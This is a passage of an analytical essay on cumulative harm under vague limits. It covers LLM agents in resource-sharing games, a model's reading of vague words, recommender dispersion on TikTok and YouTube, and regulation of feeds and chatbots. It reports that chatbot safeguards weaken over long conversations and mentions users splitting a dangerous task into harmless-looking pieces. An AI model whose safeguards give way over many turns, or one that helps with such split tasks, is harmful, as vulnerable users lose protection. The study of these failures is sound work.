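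That matters for the river, where nobody could state an exact limit. Asking "what if every farm took this much?" would still reveal that six farms taking 100 units each would ruin the fish. It wouldn't help much with a plan that brought the total to 350, because the river would then be in a borderline state.

### Newer models in the same lake

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) ran a harder version of the fishery with eight newer models. Every agent needs 7 tons a round to survive, so taking too little is also fatal. In half of the main runs, the agents could write laws, such as a cap on catches, as short computer programs and vote on them. The table shows how often runs with plentiful fish lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Each figure comes from only five runs.

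| Model | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 80% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 60% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 60% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 60% | 20% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% |

The averages are 52.5 and 75 per cent, but the difference is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. These figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2024 because the rules differ. The models are also already behind the best available.

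Mistral Large 3 failed because its agents fished too little. Without laws, they never took more than the lake could replace, but on average only 1.6 of the five were alive at the end. GPT-5.4 Mini's results suggest that every agent simply took the 7 tons it needed each round, which made the model's fishing look ideal. When the lake's capacity shrank from 100 tons to 65, agents had to build up a reserve early to survive, and all five of GPT-5.4 Mini's runs ended after eight rounds. Across all the models, only 5 per cent of runs in the shrinking lake were free of starvation, with or without laws.

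In the harshest version, the lake could no longer feed five agents. They often proposed laws that would remove a member but seldom passed them. Rehm then put different forms of one such law to a vote. It passed 8 per cent of the time when the ballot named an agent to be removed immediately, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. The difference remained even when voters were shown the full program. People who doubt that they will stop in time have a similar reason to agree on a limit early, before anyone knows whose pump it will shut off. But voters may not later defend a rule that passed because nobody could see whom it would harm.

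Changing how agents reason can also help. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared two procedures in GovSim without communication. In one, each agent predicted what the others would do and responded to that. In the other, each agent worked out a division of labour from the shared situation and its own assigned role. The total gain was 207 with the first procedure and 400 with the second. Identical agents are poor at guessing how to differ, which is a concern if six copies of one controller share a river.

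### Equal shares as a habit

An agent can stay within a limit without responding to the danger. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in a threshold game with six players, who each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, all players lose their remaining units with probability *p*, which they know.

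The target of 120 works out to 2 units per player per round. A player who gives that much ends with 20 units, whereas if nobody gives anything, each player keeps 40 × (1 − *p*) on average. Contributing therefore makes sense for the group only if *p* is above one half. When people played by these rules in an earlier experiment, half of the groups reached the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

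Four of the five models gave about 20 units each at every risk above zero. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also gave when the risk was zero and giving could achieve nothing. In a separate question, several models correctly identified which strategy earned more at a given risk, but they played the same way regardless. Telling the agents that only their own payoff mattered stopped most of the giving at zero risk by two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but they still gave about 20 units at a risk of 10 per cent. Strong risk aversion might explain their giving at 10 per cent, but it can't explain giving at zero risk.

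Equal sharing was also fragile. Qwen3-235B usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so its groups reached the target in only 2 per cent of games. Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached it, almost always with exactly 120 units. This left no margin for one partner's mistake, and when one Qwen agent replaced one of the six, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

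These agents could work out an equal share by dividing the target of 120 units by six players and ten rounds. Deleting two hints about equal shares from the prompt didn't reduce contributions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still gave exactly 2 units a round. If the instructions had asked the group to contribute "enough", the agents would have had no target number to divide. Good behaviour in this game is therefore weak evidence that agents would show restraint when nobody states a number.

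### A reserve with no stated limit

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to the pump's in *Draining the Energy Commons*. Four copies of a model play households that share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The reserve holds up to 60 kilowatt-hours at first and refills fastest when it is half full. Heavy use gradually lowers its capacity, and the damage carries over from round to round. Each agent is told to keep its own electricity running. The agents see the reserve's level, its condition and the energy it should gain that day, and they know that heavy use can reduce what is available later. Nobody tells them what level of use is sustainable or how many rounds remain, and they can't communicate.

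After using their own power, the four households together need 11 kilowatt-hours a round from the reserve. All three models tested (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3) kept the reserve at or very near its most productive level when it could replace either 13.75 or exactly 11 kilowatt-hours a round, but drew it down when it could replace at most 10. When it could replace only 9.17, its average shortfall below that level was between 39 and 58 per cent, depending on the model, and it usually fell below the level between the fifth and seventh rounds.

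The agents could have avoided this by switching off some of their demand, putting more of their spare daytime power into the reserve, or asking for less from it. Under the same conditions, a calculated policy that valued later service nearly as much as current service kept the reserve healthy. This held even when each household looked after only itself, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the result. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compare the agents to impatient optimisers, but they observed only how the agents used the reserve and can't say what caused that behaviour.

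This is evidence that agents may preserve a resource while their ordinary needs happen to fit within its limits, and overrun those limits as soon as their needs exceed them. It is less clear whether they overused the resource because they didn't know the sustainable level, since no group in the study was given that number. Comparing agents that know the level with agents that don't would help settle this.

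Hiding a limit doesn't make it vague, either. In a game from *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), agents contribute to a project that pays nothing until their running total reaches a hidden threshold. They know that the threshold exists but not that it is 800 tokens. There is an exact number for them to discover, as there is for a farmer on the river that collapses at 412 units.

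### Vague words turned into numbers

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested a vague instruction instead of a vague limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 controlled the percentage of working time that a role spent on innovation. Tabach prompted it to increase this percentage, describing the size of the increase with one of ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", and the model had to answer with a number. Tabach ran 6,620 trials, half at a temperature of zero and half at 0.7. The figures below are from the trials at temperature zero.

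Without a stated starting point, the ten words produced only five different typical answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 50 per cent, "moderately" produced 45, and "drastically" and "dramatically" produced 70. When the prompt stated the current percentage, that number usually affected the answer far more than the word did. The gap between weak and strong words was about 40 percentage points when the role's starting percentage was near zero, but when it was 75, all ten words produced 80.

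At a starting point of 89 per cent, close to the maximum of 100, the model's behaviour split in three:

- After the five weaker words, from "slightly" to "moderately", it always made a small increase.
- After "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it made no change in any of 30 trials each, and after "dramatically" it made none in 29 of 30. It usually explained that the percentages had to add up to 100.
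- After "drastically", it acted in 28 of 30 trials and typically went to about 91 per cent.

Two words that most people would treat as synonyms led to opposite actions. Refusing a large increase when there is no room for one is reasonable, and the model may have interpreted "drastically" as "as far as possible". But an operator who had seen only the behaviour at 50 per cent would have had no warning of the change. Making the model's answers more random didn't remove this change.

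Tabach tested one model and no people, so the study can't show that the model is worse than a human assistant at interpreting these words. Every trial also started afresh, so the study didn't test repeated requests, such as an operator asking for "slightly more" water every morning, which can add up to a ruinous total just as a daily allowance can. The experiment's maximum of 100 per cent was fixed by arithmetic, so the trials show how a model handles a vague word near a sharp limit but don't test its handling of a vague limit.

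### Testing restraint when there is no exact limit

Exact limits make it easy for experimenters to count failures, and they also affect what counts as good play. In the disaster game in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), the total payoff is highest when exactly the required number of players contribute, and any further contribution is wasted. Huynh and colleagues similarly count anything above 120 units as a loss. Near a vague limit, some of this excess would be a sensible margin, though no one could say exactly how much.

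An experiment could still test an agent's restraint without setting a limit, by changing things that shouldn't affect where it stops. Suppose a controller is told to water the crops without doing unacceptable harm to the fish, and can read both the meter and the fish count. In some seasons it chooses whether to pump each additional unit of water, and in others it chooses in steps of 50 units. If it typically stops at 300 units with the large steps and 450 with the small ones, the experimenter can conclude that small steps make it pump more, without knowing which total is right. The experimenter could make the same comparison with a controller that loses its record of past pumping halfway through the season, or one that hears "slightly more" ten times instead of "considerably more" once.

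A controller that always stopped at 590 units would pass all these consistency tests and still ruin the river, so the experimenter would also need people's judgements of which totals are clearly acceptable and which clearly aren't. Models could supply more judgements, but their answers change with the wording of the question. People should also play the same seasons, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a controller that drifts from 300 to 450 units is worse than the farmer it replaces.

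## Deployed systems and laws that deal with accumulated harm

Video platforms already run controllers with a problem like the pump's. Their recommender systems choose each viewer's next video, and some kinds of video seem harmless once but may do damage in quantity. In *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations* (2021), TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid showing people a series of videos about extreme dieting, sadness or breakups. It described such videos as "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters".

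### Limits on repetition in video feeds

TikTok already had a simpler, exact rule against recommending two videos in a row from the same creator or with the same sound. Software can apply it easily because every creator and sound has an identifier. To limit sad videos, someone first has to decide which videos are sad and then how many are too many, and both boundaries are vague. Grover and Wang, who manage safety and content products at TikTok, later described several treatments. TikTok removes videos that break its rules and keeps others out of the main feed because they don't suit a broad audience. A third treatment, the only one of these that limits quantity, is to show fewer videos on some topics that could affect people badly.

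YouTube introduced a similar limit for teenagers in autumn 2023. According to YouTube's *Building content recommendations to meet the unique needs of teens and pre-teens*, the limit first applied to three categories of video and now covers six. They include videos that idealise certain body weights, videos of intimidation without physical contact, and bad financial advice. Outside specialists in child development and media helped choose the categories. When YouTube extended the limits in Europe, it explained that teenagers are more likely than adults to think badly of themselves after seeing repeated messages about ideal standards. Google's *Investing to protect teen wellbeing on YouTube* describes spreading these videos out so that teenagers don't watch them repetitively. The company names the categories but doesn't give a limit in videos per hour or per month.

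Spreading out sad videos doesn't cap how many a person sees. If a platform shows at most one sad video in every ten, someone who watches 300 videos a day could still see 30 sad ones a day, or nearly 11,000 a year. That limit may be enough if the harm comes from seeing many sad videos close together and viewers recover during the cheerful ones in between. But if each sad video has a small lasting effect, spreading them out only slows the damage, like the permit for five units of water a day.

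### Outside tests of TikTok's feed

Critics call a feed a "rabbit hole" when it shows more and more videos on one theme. For Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a researcher ran three TikTok accounts in France that gave the user's age as 13. The researcher watched videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipped everything else. After 15 to 20 minutes, almost every video in all three feeds concerned mental health, and up to half were sad or depressive. Two accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three did within three hours. Amnesty found no sign that TikTok was breaking up the stream of videos on this theme.

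Few real viewers are so single-minded, so a second test used milder viewing histories. The researchers copied parts of one account's history onto new automated accounts, which each collected 201 recommendations without reacting to any. Sad or depressive videos made up almost 13 per cent of the recommendations when they were 4.9 per cent of the history, and 16 per cent when they were 7.6 per cent. Watching videos about self-harm also led to more of them being recommended, but the effect was weaker.

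Personalisation may not explain all of the jump from 4.9 to 13 per cent, because all three manual accounts were shown sad videos in their first five minutes, before showing any interest in them. The recommended share also rose with the watched share, which is better evidence of personalisation. But each figure comes from two accounts and 402 recommendations, so the difference between 13 and 16 per cent is within sampling error. Amnesty acknowledges that 12 automated accounts are a small sample, and that real users also like, save and share videos, which gives TikTok more data for its recommendations.

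Amnesty compares its results with the case of Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old who died by suicide. Roughly 13 per cent of the 16,000 Instagram posts she viewed in her last six months concerned suicide, depression or self-harm, and a coroner found that social media had contributed to her death. Amnesty found the same percentage, but the totals are very different, at about 52 of 402 recommended videos in its results and about 2,080 posts in Russell's case. A recommender also has to stop before the harm happens, with only an estimate of each viewer's vulnerability, whereas a coroner can judge the total afterwards.

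We also can't tell from these tests how well dispersion works. They record what the feed served, and nobody outside TikTok knows what it would have served without dispersion. If 30 per cent of the videos would have been sad, dispersion more than halves that share, but if it would have been 13 per cent anyway, dispersion does nothing.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm* (2025) describes a test of YouTube and reports that the platform was failing to enforce its policy of removing or age-restricting harmful videos about eating disorders. A single such video breaks the policy, so we can learn little from the test about how YouTube handles repetition.

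### The European case against TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess "systemic risks", including risks to mental health, and to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. On 6 November 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had failed to do either. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach of Digital Services*, the Commission attributes the harm to "endless and repeated exposure" to videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials described this as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. TikTok may still contest the finding, and its owner, ByteDance, could be fined up to 6 per cent of annual revenue.

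In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) examines TikTok's 2025 risk report to regulators. In it, TikTok accepts that repeated viewing can harm people even when every video follows its rules. Its main safeguard is a set of "dispersion models" that avoid series of similar videos, but the report doesn't specify how much repetition they allow. TikTok writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

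TikTok rates the remaining risk as "medium", and that single rating also covers excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. Its evidence includes the number of videos it removed. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, for example, it removed 20,766 user-reported videos under its suicide and self-harm policy. Isola objects that removals can't measure dispersion, because dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. TikTok could remove the same number of videos and still show someone a single permitted theme all evening.

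TikTok rejects the Commission's account as "fundamentally inaccurate" (quoted in Dittmer, 2026, *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media*). Dittmer, who writes for Amnesty, thinks the act doesn't set clear enough standards in advance and leaves regulators to prove a breach. The Commission opened its investigation in February 2024, so even this preliminary finding took 33 months. Dittmer wants binding design rules, such as an end to autoplay and infinite scrolling, and wants companies to prove they comply.

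A ban on autoplay would be much quicker to enforce than a duty to be "effective", since anyone can see whether a video starts by itself, but the ban wouldn't settle how many sad videos are too many. Because the duty is vague, a platform can't satisfy it by relabelling videos to stay under a published number, but TikTok also can't be sure in advance what would satisfy it.

### Measurements that only the companies can make

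To test whether dispersion protects anyone, a researcher would need data on what real people watched over months and how they fared with and without the feature. A platform can collect much of this data by switching the feature off for a random group of users, though it may have ethical reasons not to do so for children.

TikTok has run experiments of this kind on other features. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) compares the risk reports that TikTok and Meta published in Europe with internal documents from American lawsuits. In one TikTok experiment, the company's screen-time tools cut minors' use by about 10 minutes on weekdays and 15 at weekends. TikTok's leadership had decided to accept a reduction of no more than 5 per cent from such tools, which is about 12 minutes for a teenager who spends 242 minutes a day on the app.

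The European risk reports contain few measurements like these, so regulators have good reason to demand them. The lawsuits haven't yet provided the missing information on dispersion, because the documents released by early 2026 contained little about the risks of recommenders. Most of the released documents also support the plaintiffs, and the companies say they haven't yet had a full opportunity to present other evidence.

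Even if TikTok had complete data showing that every extra hundred sad videos raised a teenager's risk of depression by a tenth of a percentage point, regulators would still have to decide what total number of videos was unacceptable.

### Long conversations with chatbots

Conversations with chatbots can become harmful over time in two ways. The chatbot's safeguards may weaken until it gives a reply that is dangerous by itself. Or a person may come to depend on the chatbot after hundreds of replies that are each kind, which is a cumulative harm in the stricter sense.

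In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations. The company wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentioned suicide, but after many messages might give an answer that went against its safeguards. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained more than 95 per cent reliable in difficult long conversations. How reassuring this is depends on whether the figure counts replies or whole conversations. If 95 per cent of replies are acceptable and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 difficult replies has only an 8 per cent chance of containing no failure, whereas if the figure applies to whole conversations, 95 per cent of them contain none.

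OpenAI also published a working definition of unhealthy emotional reliance. The company looks for signs that a person is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated how often this and two other problems appeared in ChatGPT conversations, and had clinicians compare the new GPT-5 model's answers with the older GPT-4o's.

| Possible sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired answers |
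|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 52% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 42% |

With about 800 million weekly users at the time, the 0.15 per cent who showed signs of attachment in a given week came to around 1.2 million people. But you can't tell from a weekly share how the harm builds up. If the same people show these signs every week, the share over a year is still 0.15 per cent, and their reliance may be deep. If they are different people each week, up to 7.8 per cent of users show signs at some point in the year, perhaps only briefly. OpenAI could distinguish these cases by following accounts over time, but outsiders can't.

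The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 answers and agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71 to 77 per cent of the time. They would agree 50 per cent of the time by chance if each approved half of the answers, and 68 per cent of the time if each approved 80 per cent. Agreement of 71 per cent would be moderately better than chance in the first case and only slightly better in the second. The clinicians were judging answers, so these figures don't measure whether they would agree on the month in which somebody's attachment became unhealthy.

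In a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), 981 participants used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it more reported more loneliness and emotional dependence. However, participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may also have led to heavier use, and four weeks is short for a harm that may take years to develop.

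### Instructions that companies publish for their models

In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic deals with harm across many users by treating each reply as a policy. It asks Claude to imagine the same message coming from a thousand different people and to choose the reply that would be best for the whole group. A request may be too dangerous to answer even if only one sender in a million would misuse the reply, while another may be fine to answer even if most senders have bad intentions, because the reply could do little harm.

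This is close to Kagan's argument about expected harm. Imagining a thousand conversations works less easily for a tiny harm that occurs in each one, such as a little too much flattery, because Claude will see the total only if it doesn't round each instance down to zero.

Another passage in the constitution resembles Vance's argument about joining a harmful group. People who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, and Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of those "many hands" and refuse to help. Claude can't excuse its contribution by pointing out that someone else would have made it.

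AI companies' instructions to their models are vaguer about harm that builds up over many turns. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and warns Claude about users who split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces. OpenAI instructs its models to support people's ties with others and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance, in a section added to its Model Spec in October 2025. Neither company gives a maximum number of hours or messages. Anthropic sets a few absolute prohibitions, but restricts them to flagrant cases and leaves less clear ones to Claude's judgement.

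A model can't judge accumulated harm without information about what has already happened. One that starts each conversation afresh is like the amnesiac self-torturer, who never learns how far he has already gone. It may detect that a user has been talking to it for six hours, but it has no record of the previous six evenings unless the company gives it a memory or a running total. It also has no access to what its other copies are telling other users. The company itself therefore has to add up totals over months or across millions of users.

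### Laws that leave the threshold to officials

American environmental review was an early attempt to make officials add up small harms. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies study the effects of projects such as dams and roads before approving them. Regulations from 1978 required them to include cumulative effects, which could arise from "individually minor but collectively significant actions" over time. The regulations gave no figure for "significant", so each agency had to decide what counted. They also set no limit on the total harm, so an agency could approve a project even after finding that the total would be ruinous, provided it had studied the effects properly.

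The White House Council on Environmental Quality dropped the passage on cumulative effects from its National Environmental Policy Act regulations in 2020 and restored it in 2022. It repealed the regulations altogether in 2025 and made the repeal final in January 2026. The act still requires agencies to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, but each agency now uses its own procedures to decide which effects to add together. In May 2025, the Supreme Court also ruled that an agency reviewing an 88-mile railway in Utah didn't have to study the separate oil projects the line might encourage, and told courts to defer to agencies on such questions. These changes let officials reach decisions faster, but also make it easier for them to approve a series of projects that each look minor.

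The EU's AI Act also uses a vague standard. Since February 2025 it has prohibited AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause or are reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". The prohibition doesn't mention accumulation, but a recital, an explanatory passage before the binding articles, adds that the harm may accumulate over time. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 list cumulative effects among the factors to consider, along with severity, scale, duration and whether the harm is reversible. They call for a case-by-case assessment and give no numerical threshold.

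This lets a regulator act against a harm that nobody foresaw. But a company in the borderline zone risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover without knowing where the zone ends. The prohibition is also limited to harm from manipulation or exploitation. An adult who slowly gives up his friends for an honest, pleasant chatbot may suffer a significant harm that the act doesn't cover.

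Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 is more explicit about repetition. It counts harm from how content spreads, such as repeated messages to one person, as well as harm from the content itself. The act protects children from the kinds of content it names and from any other content that presents "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children". Ofcom, the regulator, has to interpret at least three vague words in that phrase. Its guidance treats repeated exposure to harmful content, and harmful combinations of content, as cumulative harm.

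Ofcom's codes, which took effect in July 2025, tell platforms to keep content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's feeds altogether. Platforms therefore don't have to decide how many such videos are too many, but they still have to decide which videos count, such as whether a melancholy song about disappearing "encourages" suicide. For less severe material, the codes ask platforms to give it less prominence, which leaves open how much less.

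### Fixed numbers in place of vague standards

Some companies and legislators set a numerical limit. According to Chapman and Steinberg, a TikTok document labelled six hours or more a day "objective harmful usage" and put this at the 99th percentile. Such a limit is easy to apply, but a percentile depends on how much other people use the app. If everyone doubled their time, the 99th percentile would rise to 12 hours, and six hours would no longer be unusual. The students who judged blue dots shifted their standard in a similar way when the mix of dots changed. A limit based on lost sleep or symptoms of depression wouldn't change with other people's use, though somebody would still have to decide how much lost sleep was too much.

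California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to remind users they know are minors to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. By default, the reminder must appear at least every three hours during a continuing interaction. Harm doesn't begin at exactly three hours, but a parent, a company and a court can all check whether the reminder appeared. They couldn't check a duty to prevent "excessive" use in the same way.

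The number only triggers a reminder, and the child may carry on afterwards. It also depends on what counts as a "continuing" interaction, which is itself vague. Suppose a child talks to a chatbot for two hours before school and two hours after it, and the operator treats these as separate interactions. After 30 days the child has spent 120 hours with the chatbot and received no reminders. Apple's daily privacy allowance had the same weakness, because it reset each morning.

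A weekly or monthly total would close this gap, but the operator would have to recognise the same child across sessions and devices and keep a record of that child. Amnesty wants TikTok to do less of this tracking, and especially to stop inferring children's emotional states from what they watch. The two aims conflict less than they appear to, because a platform can count the hours it has provided, or the sad videos it has served, without guessing how the child feels. However, a stored list of the sad videos served to a 13-year-old is itself revealing.
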